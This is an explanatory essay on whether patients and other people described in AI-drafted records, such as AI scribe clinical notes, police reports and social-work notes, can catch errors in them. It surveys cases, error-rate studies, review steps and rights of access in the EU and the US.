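# Using affected people to find errors in AI-generated records about them

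## AI-written records and the people they describe

Subject review means letting people read the records that organisations keep about them and report errors. Credit bureaus and hospitals have run versions of it for decades. Some patient groups and researchers now propose it as a safeguard for AI-written records, which are stored texts, summaries or entries about an identifiable person that an AI system drafted, whether or not a human signed them. The subject is the person a record is about, and the record holder is the organisation that keeps the record and can change it. In most settings a professional should check the AI system's draft before it goes on file. Subject review adds another reader, who usually has no training in the work but knows a good deal about the events.

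*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London case that involved both kinds of checking. A healthy man in his mid-twenties received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and they looked through his notes together. He then requested his full records and traced the diagnosis to a summary generated by Annie, a document-processing tool from the company Anima Health. Around the date of that entry, he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary omitted this and instead listed chest pain, shortness of breath, probable angina, type 2 diabetes, a set of medicines with doses, and a hospital address of "456 Care Road, Health City".

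Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), told Nolan that a staff member checking the summary had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. Noble called this a one-off human error. Another NHS employee thought such mistakes were fairly inevitable with a tool that produces completely inaccurate summaries, and added that many elderly or less literate patients might never know anything was wrong. This patient found out only because the false diagnosis had triggered a screening invitation.

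### Where AI systems write records

The best-documented AI-written records come from AI scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, cited an online survey by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners in which 40% of respondents said in November 2025 that they regularly used one, up from 22% in August 2024. Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, described adoption in primary care, outpatient clinics and emergency departments in England. Mental health providers are also adopting recording tools, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). Pursuit's *We need to regulate the 'Wild West' of medical AI scribes* noted that the same products draft discharge summaries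 and referral letters, so a letter containing a mistake can be sent before anybody reads the note it is based on.

Gefen described a study of 263 clinicians in six US health systems, in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. The study had no control group and relied heavily on the clinicians' self-reports, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it helps explain why doctors want the software and why adoption has been fast.

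Unlike a scribe, which works from a conversation, Annie processes documents that arrive at a practice and suggests a summary and codes. Outside healthcare, police forces in the United States use Draft One, which the body-camera maker Axon introduced in 2024, to turn the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report. Social workers in a number of English councils use Magic Notes, from the company Beam, to record meetings and draft case notes.

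Chatbots also write about named people when a user asks who somebody is. In 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of a man after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered his children. An answer like that becomes a record once somebody stores it. For instance, a manager might paste it into a job applicant's file, and the applicant would rarely learn that it exists.

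These systems' error rates vary by product and setting, but auditors in Ontario found at least one inaccuracy in procurement tests of each of the 20 AI scribe systems the province had approved, according to Futurism's *Tell Me, Doc*. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from England's patient watchdog Healthwatch, does not settle whether AI scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians do, but it describes a patient who found an AI-assisted clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones.

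### Why the subject might catch what others miss

An auditor reading a clinical note six months later can check whether it is complete and consistent, but not whether the patient said what it records. Gefen reported the case of Rebecca Green, an Australian patient who read a letter from her urologist to her family doctor after surgery for kidney stones. The letter said that Green was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, and that this could explain earlier bleeding around the kidney. Green had never taken them. Nothing in the wording would have alerted an outsider, since the claim fitted the medical story and explained a symptom. By contrast, any attentive reader could have noticed the invented address in the London summary.

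In a California lawsuit, Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, says he discovered that a clinic had recorded his July 2025 appointment only when he read his notes. De Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* that he alleges Abridge, the AI scribe in use, automatically inserted statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". Saucedo says he was not advised and did not consent. Sharp would not comment on pending litigation. If the allegations are true, an auditor checking the charts for consent would have found it recorded in every case, but Saucedo could tell from reading his notes that the statement was false because he had been in the room.

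Subjects also have a stake in what is in their records. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury when she found the claim, and she feared that a reference to illegal drugs in a medical document could damage her case. That gave her good reason to read closely and complain. But a patient in her position might also want to remove a true reference to drug use, so a record holder cannot simply accept every correction a subject proposes.

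A clinic that produces 20,000 notes a year and audits 200 of them checks 1%. It could also ask every patient to check their own notes. This would cost the clinic little at first, partly because patients would do the reading unpaid, but costs would rise once they began replying.

Blease, Salmi and colleagues (2021), in *Patients, clinicians and open notes*, make a philosophical case for taking patients' knowledge seriously. Their argument draws on Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, which occurs when listeners give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about a group the speaker belongs to. They argue that patients know things about their symptoms, treatment and care that clinicians do not, and that clinicians often discount this knowledge by assuming that ill people are confused or overwrought. They quote a nurse's online comment that showing families the notes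 is like showing someone stock market numbers and expecting a forecast.

Few patients could tell from a record whether a dose suits their kidney function, because that is a medical question. But they need no training to know whether they take mushrooms or came in with a sore throat. Blease and colleagues concede that some illnesses interfere with judgement and that patients, like doctors, can be credited with knowledge they lack. People are therefore good judges of part of a record about them, and which part depends on the person and the document.

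*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as one or more people deliberately monitoring its operation and output and intervening when something needs correcting. To monitor, overseers must have the relevant information, detect signs of trouble and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and a workable action to take. The people a record describes often have information that nobody else has, but they have almost no power to intervene because only the record holder can alter the file. The paper also insists that organisations explicitly assign and train overseers, whereas nobody assigns or trains patients for this role. Subject review can therefore supply part of the monitoring, but it depends on staff for the rest of the oversight.

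People tend to come forward late when no scheme invites them to check their records. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or the organisations behind them. Affected individuals usually complained or sued in reaction to a loss or harm they had already suffered. Organisations often responded by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting the means of challenge or delaying. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their collection would miss quiet corrections that went smoothly. Still, the London patient fits the pattern, since he began looking after a false diagnosis had produced a letter. A routine invitation to read the summary might have led him to read it sooner.

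### Where the idea came from

The idea that people should be able to inspect and correct their own files is more than fifty years old. American credit bureaus once kept files on consumers who had no general right to see them. The bureaus' customers were lenders, so a consumer with a wrong entry had little leverage. In 1970 Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which let consumers learn the substance of their files, required lenders that refused credit because of a report to name the bureau that supplied it, and required bureaus to reinvestigate entries that consumers disputed.

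Three years later an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), prompted by the spread of computerised files. The committee proposed a code of fair information practices with five principles:

- No organisation should keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it.
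- People should be able to stop an organisation from using information gathered for one purpose for another without their consent.
- People should be able to correct or amend a record about themselves.
- Organisations should make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

Congress put much of this code into the Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies. The European Union included the rights to see and correct one's personal data in its 1995 data-protection directive and kept them in the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018.

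American patients gained access to their medical notes in two stages. They first gained a right to copies through the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, though Blease and colleagues recount that providers could charge a fee and usually had 30 days to respond. Federal rules under the Act also let patients request an amendment, meaning a correction or added statement attached to the record. The second stage was open notes, which means letting patients read their clinicians' notes, usually online. A trial that began in 2010 tested this with 105 primary care doctors in Boston, Pennsylvania and Seattle and more than 13,000 of their patients. Its organisers mainly wanted to know whether reading the notes would help patients understand and manage their care, and whether it would burden the doctors; finding errors was a side benefit. When the year-long trial ended, no participating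 doctor chose to stop sharing notes.

Sweden also moved early. The Uppsala region gave all adult residents online access to their notes in 2012, despite strong opposition from doctors, and opponents reported the project to nine authorities. The service went national in 2015, and every region had it by the end of 2018. In the United States, federal rules have required providers since April 2021 to give patients immediate electronic access on request, with few exceptions. These systems predate AI scribes. Their designers expected clinicians to write the notes, so the systems do not necessarily show patients when software wrote the text.

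### The steps of subject review

An error in an AI-written record gets fixed through subject review only if eight things happen in order.

1. The record holder tells the subject that the record exists and that an AI system drafted it. Practice varies a great deal. After Saucedo sued, Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, asked other San Diego providers about their own systems. UC San Diego Health said it obtains written consent every year and verbal consent at each visit, while Scripps Health declined to discuss whether it uses such software. In Healthwatch's polling, nearly 90% of the 2,795 adults who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of any AI scribing, though in some of those appointments there may have been none.
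2. The subject gets access. This may come through a patient portal (the website or app through which patients see their records), a copied letter or a formal request.
3. The subject reads the record.
4. The subject notices the error.
5. The subject reports it to someone who can act. Healthwatch recommends that services tell patients whom to contact about errors in their records after an AI scribe has been in use.
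6. The record holder investigates. Green's urologist could not establish how the mushrooms had got into the letter, beyond suspecting the dictation or transcription. Audio would often settle such a question, but it may not last. According to the lawsuit, the clinic told Saucedo that his recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion.
7. The record holder corrects the record, and any copies. By the time Green complained, the letter had already gone to her family doctor.
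8. The record holder learns from the pattern of reports. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who uses patient reports to require retraining of a model. Green's urologist said she would review how her clinic used AI, but did not answer questions from Australia's ABC about what had changed.

The share of errors that get corrected is the product of the success rates at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people with an error in their record hear about the record and can open it, half of those read it, half of the readers notice the error, half of those who notice report it, and the record holder corrects 80% of reported errors. Then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.09, so the scheme corrects 9% of the errors, although no step loses more than half of those remaining. Doubling either the share of people who read their record or the share of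 readers who notice the error would double the result, but sending a reminder to read is usually much easier than making people better at spotting mistakes.

### Detection rate and precision

Detection rate and precision describe how well reviewers notice and report errors. Detection rate is the share of the errors present that reviewers find, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real.

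Suppose a clinic sends ten patients their AI-written notes. Five notes contain one error each, and the other five are accurate. Seven patients read their notes, including four of the five whose notes contain an error. Two of those four notice and report the error. One patient with an accurate note also reports an error, because she misremembers a dose her doctor mentioned.

The clinic has received three reports, two of them correct, so precision is 2/3, or 67%. The patients who read their notes found two of the four errors in them, a detection rate of 50%. Across all ten notes, including the three that nobody opened, the detection rate is 2/5, or 40%. The 50% rate measures how well patients spot errors when they read their notes, while the 40% rate is the share of all errors that the scheme finds. Studies that recruit people to read a record measure something like the 50% rate, so anyone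 planning a real scheme has to discount it for the people who never look.

Raising one measure can lower the other. Suppose the clinic asks its readers to report anything that seems even slightly off. They find a third error, which raises the detection rate among readers to 75%, but they also send in three more mistaken reports. Only three of the seven reports are now correct, so precision falls to 43%. Whether this is a good trade depends on what the third error would have done to the patient and how much staff time the extra investigations take.

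A record holder can calculate precision from its own log once it has investigated each report, but it cannot calculate the detection rate that way because the log omits errors that nobody noticed. A clinic that receives no reports all year might have accurate notes or patients who do not read them. To tell the difference, somebody has to count the errors independently, by comparing notes with recordings of the consultations, or run a planted-error test, in which researchers put known errors into records and count how many of them reviewers notice.

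## Which errors AI-written records contain, and which of them the subject can see

An AI scribe makes a note in two stages. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording of a consultation, then a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots, condenses the transcript into a note under the usual clinical headings. At Meijer and de Jong's hospital in Amsterdam, a smartphone records the visit, and a draft appears in the patient's chart 15 to 60 seconds after the upload for the doctor to check and sign (*Transforming Cardiology with AI*, 2026).

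Transcription errors are mishearings. The Amsterdam cardiologists saw the stomach drug pantoprazole transcribed as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a remark that the patient was having no fun. Any reader would notice these errors. A mishearing that produces another plausible word is more dangerous. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found a note in which Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet.

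The language model can also produce a false note from a perfect transcript. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but the note recorded the thumb splint as applied. In another, the note recorded a heart tracing as done that day, although the patient still had to book it. Two of the three products they tested recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. The scribes also filled gaps in the audio with invented details. One note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, where the name was inaudible.

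Access to the patient's chart should prevent some of these guesses, because the software can match a spoken "diuretic" to the drug and dose on file. It does not prevent all of them: Meijer and de Jong once found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology draft after a patient talked about having had cancer.

Some errors start in the conversation itself. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, staged five visits between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician, with 20 scripted interpreter mistakes. One AI scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other 12. Of the ten mistakes in translating the patient's Spanish into English, one scribe repeated eight and the other all ten. When a patient said his throat itched and the interpreter said it burned, both notes recorded burning. Twenty mistakes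 are too few for a reliable rate, but the clinician has little chance of noticing errors of this kind, since only the patient knows what the patient said. Patients can catch them only if they can read the English note.

### How often drafts contain errors

In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis in 2024, 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how those physicians rated 356 of their own drafts. They found omissions (relevant things missing from the note) in 18% of drafts and fabrications (things nobody had said) in 11.5%. Another type of error, found in 9.3%, was misattributing or wrongly including something that did come up, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medicine in a patient's note.

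Of the rated drafts, 94.7% had no significant errors, defined as those scoring 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of potential harm. About a third had at least one problem of some severity. The 19 drafts with a significant error included one that wrongly listed diabetes for a patient and one that left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained an error that could seriously harm somebody if left uncorrected. The physicians judged from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they may not have noticed when a draft left out something they had also forgotten.

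*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial products on 11 scripts adapted from real outpatient visits. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud and then checked the notes the products drafted. They found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 drafts. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025), a British test of seven products on eight scenarios, also found that most errors were omissions.

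The audit by Fox and colleagues is much larger. They ran 142 consultations through three scribes, producing 565 notes. The consultations were of three kinds: 57 recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 American outpatient encounters, and 40 scenarios they wrote themselves. AI models compared each note with its transcript and proposed 13,678 possible errors. After a filter for importance, two models from different companies were instructed to refute each remaining error if they had a defensible case. A third model settled disagreements, and 618 errors survived. By this test, 31.3% of notes contained at least one verified error. The figure fell to 24.8% when the researchers excluded invented identities and dates, which a scribe with access to the patient's record might not produce.

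Mistakes about allergies and medicines were the largest group. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Two clinicians checked samples of the verified errors and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates mixed into the samples to be genuine errors. Either the AI reviewers were very strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever is flagged, and these samples are not enough to tell which. A further experiment at least partly supports the first explanation. When the researchers told the same model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor, the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5% in a set of 115.

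The "one note in three" figure counts only notes with errors that remained after a determined attempt to explain them away. Almost every note had something a careful reader might change, and patients reading their own notes will probably apply a standard closer to this more lenient one. A clinic that plans its staffing from a strict audit should therefore expect more reports than the audit suggests, many of them correct but minor.

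The strict test also explains why omissions made up only 23.1% of errors in this audit, far below Biro's figures. One can easily argue that a missing detail did not belong in the note, and only 6.1% of proposed omissions passed the test, compared with 24.6% of proposed fabrications. The studies' results are closer when measured by the share of notes with an omission, which Fox and colleagues put at 15.4% and Taylor and colleagues at 18%.

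### How notes written by people compare

Weiner (2024) video-recorded 49 primary care visits without scribes at Veterans Affairs clinics in the American Midwest and compared the transcripts with the clinicians' notes. Most of the issues patients raised were missing from the notes. Only 45% of the notes covered the psychosocial matters patients brought up, compared with 92% when the clinician raised them. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the transcript did not support, which Weiner attributes partly to templates that insert standard text, such as normal examination findings. In an earlier study, the same group sent actors posing as patients to 36 physicians, who left out 455 findings and recorded 181 false ones over 105 visits.

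The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the most direct comparison, in which Veterans Health Administration researchers gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from software, scored them for accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness and other qualities. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The widest gap was in a back-pain case, in which the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the software averaged 20.3, according to The Hospitalist.

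The test was hard for the software in some ways. NEJM Clinician noted that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and one had speakers wearing masks. The clinicians worked from recordings, without a patient present, so their notes may be better than those they write in a busy clinic. The scale's reliability is also doubtful. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency-department notes in which two raters' scores on an earlier version of the scale barely correlated.

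Another comparison, by a company that sells a scribe, found fabrications in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes on the same visits. Current AI drafts are probably worse on average than notes clinicians write with care. But notes written without AI in Weiner's clinics also had many omissions, and a record holder that invites patients to check only the AI-written notes would miss omissions like those.

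### What clinicians fix before signing

The subject normally reads the signed note, so some of the draft's errors should already be gone. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Of the 713 edited passages, 40% involved tests, procedures or other orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medicines and 26% diagnoses. Only about 7% changed the tone or the degree of certainty. One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg. Many edits added specialist detail to a draft that was already true, so the counts do not measure errors. The sample also included only edited notes.

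Clinicians sign many drafts without changing them. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes exactly as drafted, according to editing data from the scribe's vendor. In a European health system, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* found no recorded edits in about 42% of notes, and this share was almost the same in the first two months of use as later. Some unedited notes may have needed no changes, and neither figure shows how many errors clinicians missed.

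Better evidence comes from an experiment on a related task. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. For each of these four, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with the draft properly, and 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

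Thorough checking works. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But Meijer and de Jong admit that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and they concluded that this habit was unsafe with AI drafts. The number of scribe errors that remain in signed notes is still poorly measured, and Fox and colleagues did not try to measure it.

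### Social-work notes and police reports

There is less evidence outside medicine. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed social workers at 17 English and Scottish councils about AI transcription tools. One described a summary that indicated suicidal thoughts although the client had never mentioned any. Another said that when children talked about their parents fighting, the transcript came out as nonsense about fish fingers, flies or trees. These interviews show that such errors happen, but not how often. A false entry about suicidal thoughts could affect decisions about somebody's care or family, and a client who read it would recognise the error at once.

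The evidence on police reports also consists mainly of single cases. In Heber City, Utah, AI report-writing software that police were testing wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because a Disney film was playing in the background. A more worrying error appeared in King County, Washington. Prosecutors there told police in 2024 that they would not accept AI-drafted reports, having seen an otherwise excellent one that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon's Draft One did not keep its original drafts. Without the draft, a person who disputes a sentence may be unable to find out whether the officer or the software wrote it, although the body-camera footage can still show whether it is true.

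### What the subject can judge

Whether a subject can catch an error depends mostly on the type of statement that contains it. The table sorts statements into five types. The score example is invented, and the others come from the notes that Fox and colleagues and Guo and colleagues studied.

| Type of content | Example of an error | What the subject can judge | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
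| Biographical facts: name, job, family, allergies, medicines taken | A grandmother's cancer recorded as the mother's | Nearly all of it, from their own knowledge | Identity documents, pharmacy records, relatives |
| Events they witnessed: what people said, did and agreed | A telephone call written up with a physical examination | Most of it, while they still remember | The recording or another person who was present |
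| Technical findings: measurements, scans, what a doctor heard or felt | A blood-sugar result of 7.7 recorded as 7.0 | Whether the test took place, and the result only if they saw or heard it | The laboratory or the instrument's output |
| Opinions: diagnoses, impressions of mood or reliability | "Due to" where the clinician meant "likely due to" | Whether the professional said it to them and whether the facts behind it are right | The professional who holds the opinion |
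| Scores and inferences: risk scores, automatic codes | A risk score based on the wrong smoking status | The inputs, if the record shows them | A fresh calculation with correct inputs |

The errors in the Fox audit are almost all of the kinds that subjects judge best, partly because the researchers looked for mismatches between the note and the conversation, and a patient takes part in the whole conversation. Errors of this type should be common in real clinics too, because a scribe works mainly from what people say. Patients can still forget what they heard. A patient will know that nobody examined them over the telephone, but may not remember whether the doctor said two tablets or one.

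Opinions are the hardest entries to classify as right or wrong. A patient who reads "anxious" may feel misjudged, but the entry is accurate if the doctor did form that impression. If the impression rests on something the patient never said, the patient can correct that part. Record holders need to separate factual complaints from disagreements about judgement, or they will reject valid complaints along with the disagreements.

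### One invented note, line by line

Ruth Hadley, an invented patient, is a 58-year-old school cook who gave up smoking ten years ago. She tells her doctor that she has had a cough for six weeks and has lost weight without trying. The doctor listens to her chest and says aloud, for the recording, that there are crackles at the base of the left lung. He tells her the cough is probably the tail end of a virus and asks her to book a chest X-ray. He signs the AI scribe's draft without changing it.

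1. *"58-year-old retired cook."* Hadley still works, and she can catch this.
2. *"Cough for six weeks. Current smoker."* The first sentence is right. She can catch the second, and it matters because other clinicians will rely on it.
3. *"Crackles at right lung base."* This is the wrong side. She heard the doctor say "left base", but the phrase meant nothing to her and she is unlikely to remember it. A doctor comparing the note with the X-ray might notice.
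4. *"Chest X-ray performed."* She can catch this, because she has not had one. A colleague reading the note might assume that the result was on its way.
5. *"Impression: post-viral cough."* She can confirm that the doctor told her this, though he said "probably". She cannot judge whether he is right.
6. *"Patient appears anxious."* This is the doctor's opinion. If she replies that she was worried about losing weight, she supplies the fact that the note lacks.
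7. *"Lung cancer risk score: low."* She cannot calculate the score. The software left out her weight loss, and she could spot that only if the note listed the inputs.
8. *Nothing about weight loss.* She can catch this if she remembers mentioning it and notices that it is missing.

Not counting the lost "probably", the note contains six errors: the job, the smoking, the side of the chest, the X-ray, the score and the missing weight loss. Hadley can easily catch three of them. The missing weight loss is the error most likely to delay a serious diagnosis, but no line in the note would prompt her to notice it. If she reports it, the doctor can also correct the score.

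### Why omissions are harder to notice

Biro attributes the difficulty to the difference between recognition and recall. A reader can spot a false statement by recognising that it does not match what happened, but to spot an omission they must first recall what happened without help and then check that it is there. The task gets harder as time passes. A doctor who reviews notes at the end of a clinic has had several other conversations since, and a patient who opens the note a week later has forgotten much of the visit.

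Clinical notes repeat themselves, so a reader has to search the whole note before concluding that something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of the facts in a set of corrected notes appeared in more than one place. Notes are also selective, so a patient who notices a gap may suppose, perhaps correctly, that the doctor left the detail out on purpose.

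The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence that people miss omissions more often than false statements. According to the same paper, the doctors in the simulation with planted errors in patient messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. Those doctors were reviewing replies to written messages, so they did not have to remember a conversation, as someone checking a consultation note does. AI models that check notes against transcripts show a much clearer gap, doing little better than chance on omissions. The evidence on patients comes from studies of how many errors people notice.

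Patients usually know why they came. In Weiner's clinics the missing items were often the ones patients had raised, and Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that a review of the literature on AI scribes found a similar gap. Somebody who went to the doctor about dizziness is likely to notice if the note never mentions it. They are less likely to notice if the note leaves out the doctor's warning about when to seek urgent help, which is also the kind of detail that scribes drop or weaken. A simple aid would be to ask patients, before they open the note, to write down what they wanted to discuss and what they agreed to do next, so they can look for each item in the note.

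### Records that suit subject review

Subject review works best on a short, recent record of a meeting that the subject attended, in a language they read well. Examples include consultation notes, referral letters and social workers' notes of home visits. Subjects can sometimes find errors without having been present. The London patient with the false diabetes diagnosis had no part in producing the summary of his hospital letter, but he knew that he did not have diabetes. A summary of somebody's medical history, or a chatbot's account of who they are, is easy for them to check if they ever see it, because it consists largely of biographical facts.

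Asking subjects to find errors works poorly for scan reports, laboratory interpretations, risk scores whose inputs they can't see, and minutes of meetings that professionals held without them. It also works poorly for records from a time when the subject was unconscious, very confused or a small child, though a parent or carer who was there can sometimes check these.

A witness or suspect can say whether a police report quotes them correctly and whether an officer was there, but a suspect may also have strong reasons to dispute true statements. Their objections are most useful where footage exists to check them against.

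Many records combine information the subject knows with information they do not. A hospital discharge summary, for instance, may contain an account of how the illness began, a list of medicines, the results of several scans and a plan for follow-up. The hospital can ask the patient about how the illness began, the medicines they actually take and the plan, and ask the radiologist about the scans.

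## Getting the record to the subject, and who reads it

A patient can check parts of a discharge summary for errors only if they know the summary exists and open it, and many people never do. The law in Europe and the United States gives people a fairly strong right to see records about themselves, but rarely a right to be told that a particular record exists or that an AI system drafted it.

### Rights to notice and access

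In December 2026 the position for five kinds of record was roughly this:

| Record | Must the holder announce it to the subject? | Must the holder disclose that AI drafted it? | Can the subject get a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical note | No | Not under federal law | Yes, electronically and without delay, with few exceptions |
| Record held by an organisation in the EU | Only through a general privacy notice | Usually not | Yes, normally within a month |
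| Police report in California or Utah | No | Yes, in the report itself | Sometimes, through a criminal case or a records request |
| Police report in most other US states | No | Usually not | As above |
| US employer's notes on a job applicant | No | Usually not | Rarely, outside California |

The US medical rules that followed the 21st Century Cures Act forbid providers to obstruct access to electronic health information, with exceptions such as when release would endanger somebody. Patients have no right to psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separately. The rules do not require anyone to send a note to a patient who has not asked for it, but 95% of hospitals let patients view notes on a portal in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*.

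Since 2025, California has required a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. AI scribe notes would normally be exempt because a doctor signs them.

The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to a free first copy of their personal data, whatever their reason for asking. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German dentist had to give a patient a free copy of the dental file, even though the patient wanted it for a malpractice claim. The Regulation's rules on notice are weaker, since a clinic can describe its use of data in a standing privacy notice without mentioning individual entries. The Regulation's specific duty to disclose automation applies only to decisions made by software without real human involvement, so it doesn't cover an AI-generated note that a doctor signs.

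In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the right of access as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would let an organisation refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this would weaken an important means of discovering unlawful processing and discrimination. Under such a rule, a record holder might have turned away someone like the patient with the malpractice claim.

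Europe's data-protection authorities wanted the test to be whether the requester had an abusive intention, and the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, moved towards that. Under the draft, the record holder would have to demonstrate that intention, and repeated requests alone would not be enough. Its examples of abuse include requests meant to harm a court case or burden public authorities. A local council in a dispute with a client might try to stretch either example to cover the client's request.

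On 21 October, the member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the next stage could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position. The existing right of access therefore still applied in December.

The EU's AI Act gives people two rights concerning certain high-risk AI systems, but software that only drafts a consultation note is unlikely to qualify as high-risk. Article 26(11) obliges organisations to tell people when they use such systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of decisions based on these systems. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* recorded a deal in May 2026 to fix new dates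 for Article 26(11), and legislators had adopted the AI changes by July, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026). The Article 26(11) duty now starts in December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same list of systems, so it probably has little practical effect before then.

### Police reports

A 2025 Utah law requires police reports written with the help of generative AI to carry a disclaimer and the officer's certification that they checked the report. California's law, in force since January 2026, goes further by requiring the report to name the AI program and the police to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report. Keeping the first draft deals with the problem that Draft One doesn't save its drafts.

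Most states seem to have nothing comparable, a gap reflected in the title of Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* (2026). In New Jersey, officers in several towns already rely on AI to draft incident reports, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). Prosecutors sometimes fill the gap. Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reports on an email to Phoenix-area law enforcement agencies about disclosing AI use in written narratives.

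These disclosures mostly help prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers. Nobody has to send the report to the person it describes. A defendant normally sees it when prosecutors hand over their evidence. A witness may need to file a records request, which police can often refuse while an investigation is open.

Disclosure also depends on the officer admitting that they used AI. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, looked for rules on officers who tidy up a narrative with tools such as a free chatbot on a personal phone, and found none above the agency level. California's law should in principle cover a report written that way, but an agency cannot enforce the labeling requirement if it does not know the officer used AI.

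### How many people read their notes

The best national figures for the United States come from a federal survey of 7,278 adults in 2024. *Individuals' Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* (Richwine, 2025) reports that 77% of adults said a provider or insurer had offered them online access to their medical records, and 65% had used it in the past year, up from 25% in 2014. *How Digitization of Patient Access Empowered Patients*, a summary from the same federal office (ASTP), reports that about 80% of portal users viewed clinical notes.

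Multiplying the last two figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, so about half of American adults looked at a clinical note at least once that year. Out of every 100 adults, about 23 reported that they were not offered access, 12 were offered access but did not use it, 13 used a portal without opening a note, and 52 opened one. Some of the 23 may not have seen a doctor that year. Still, the people who did not read a note are spread fairly evenly across these groups, so a hospital that only signs up more portal users would miss those who already have an account and never open the notes.

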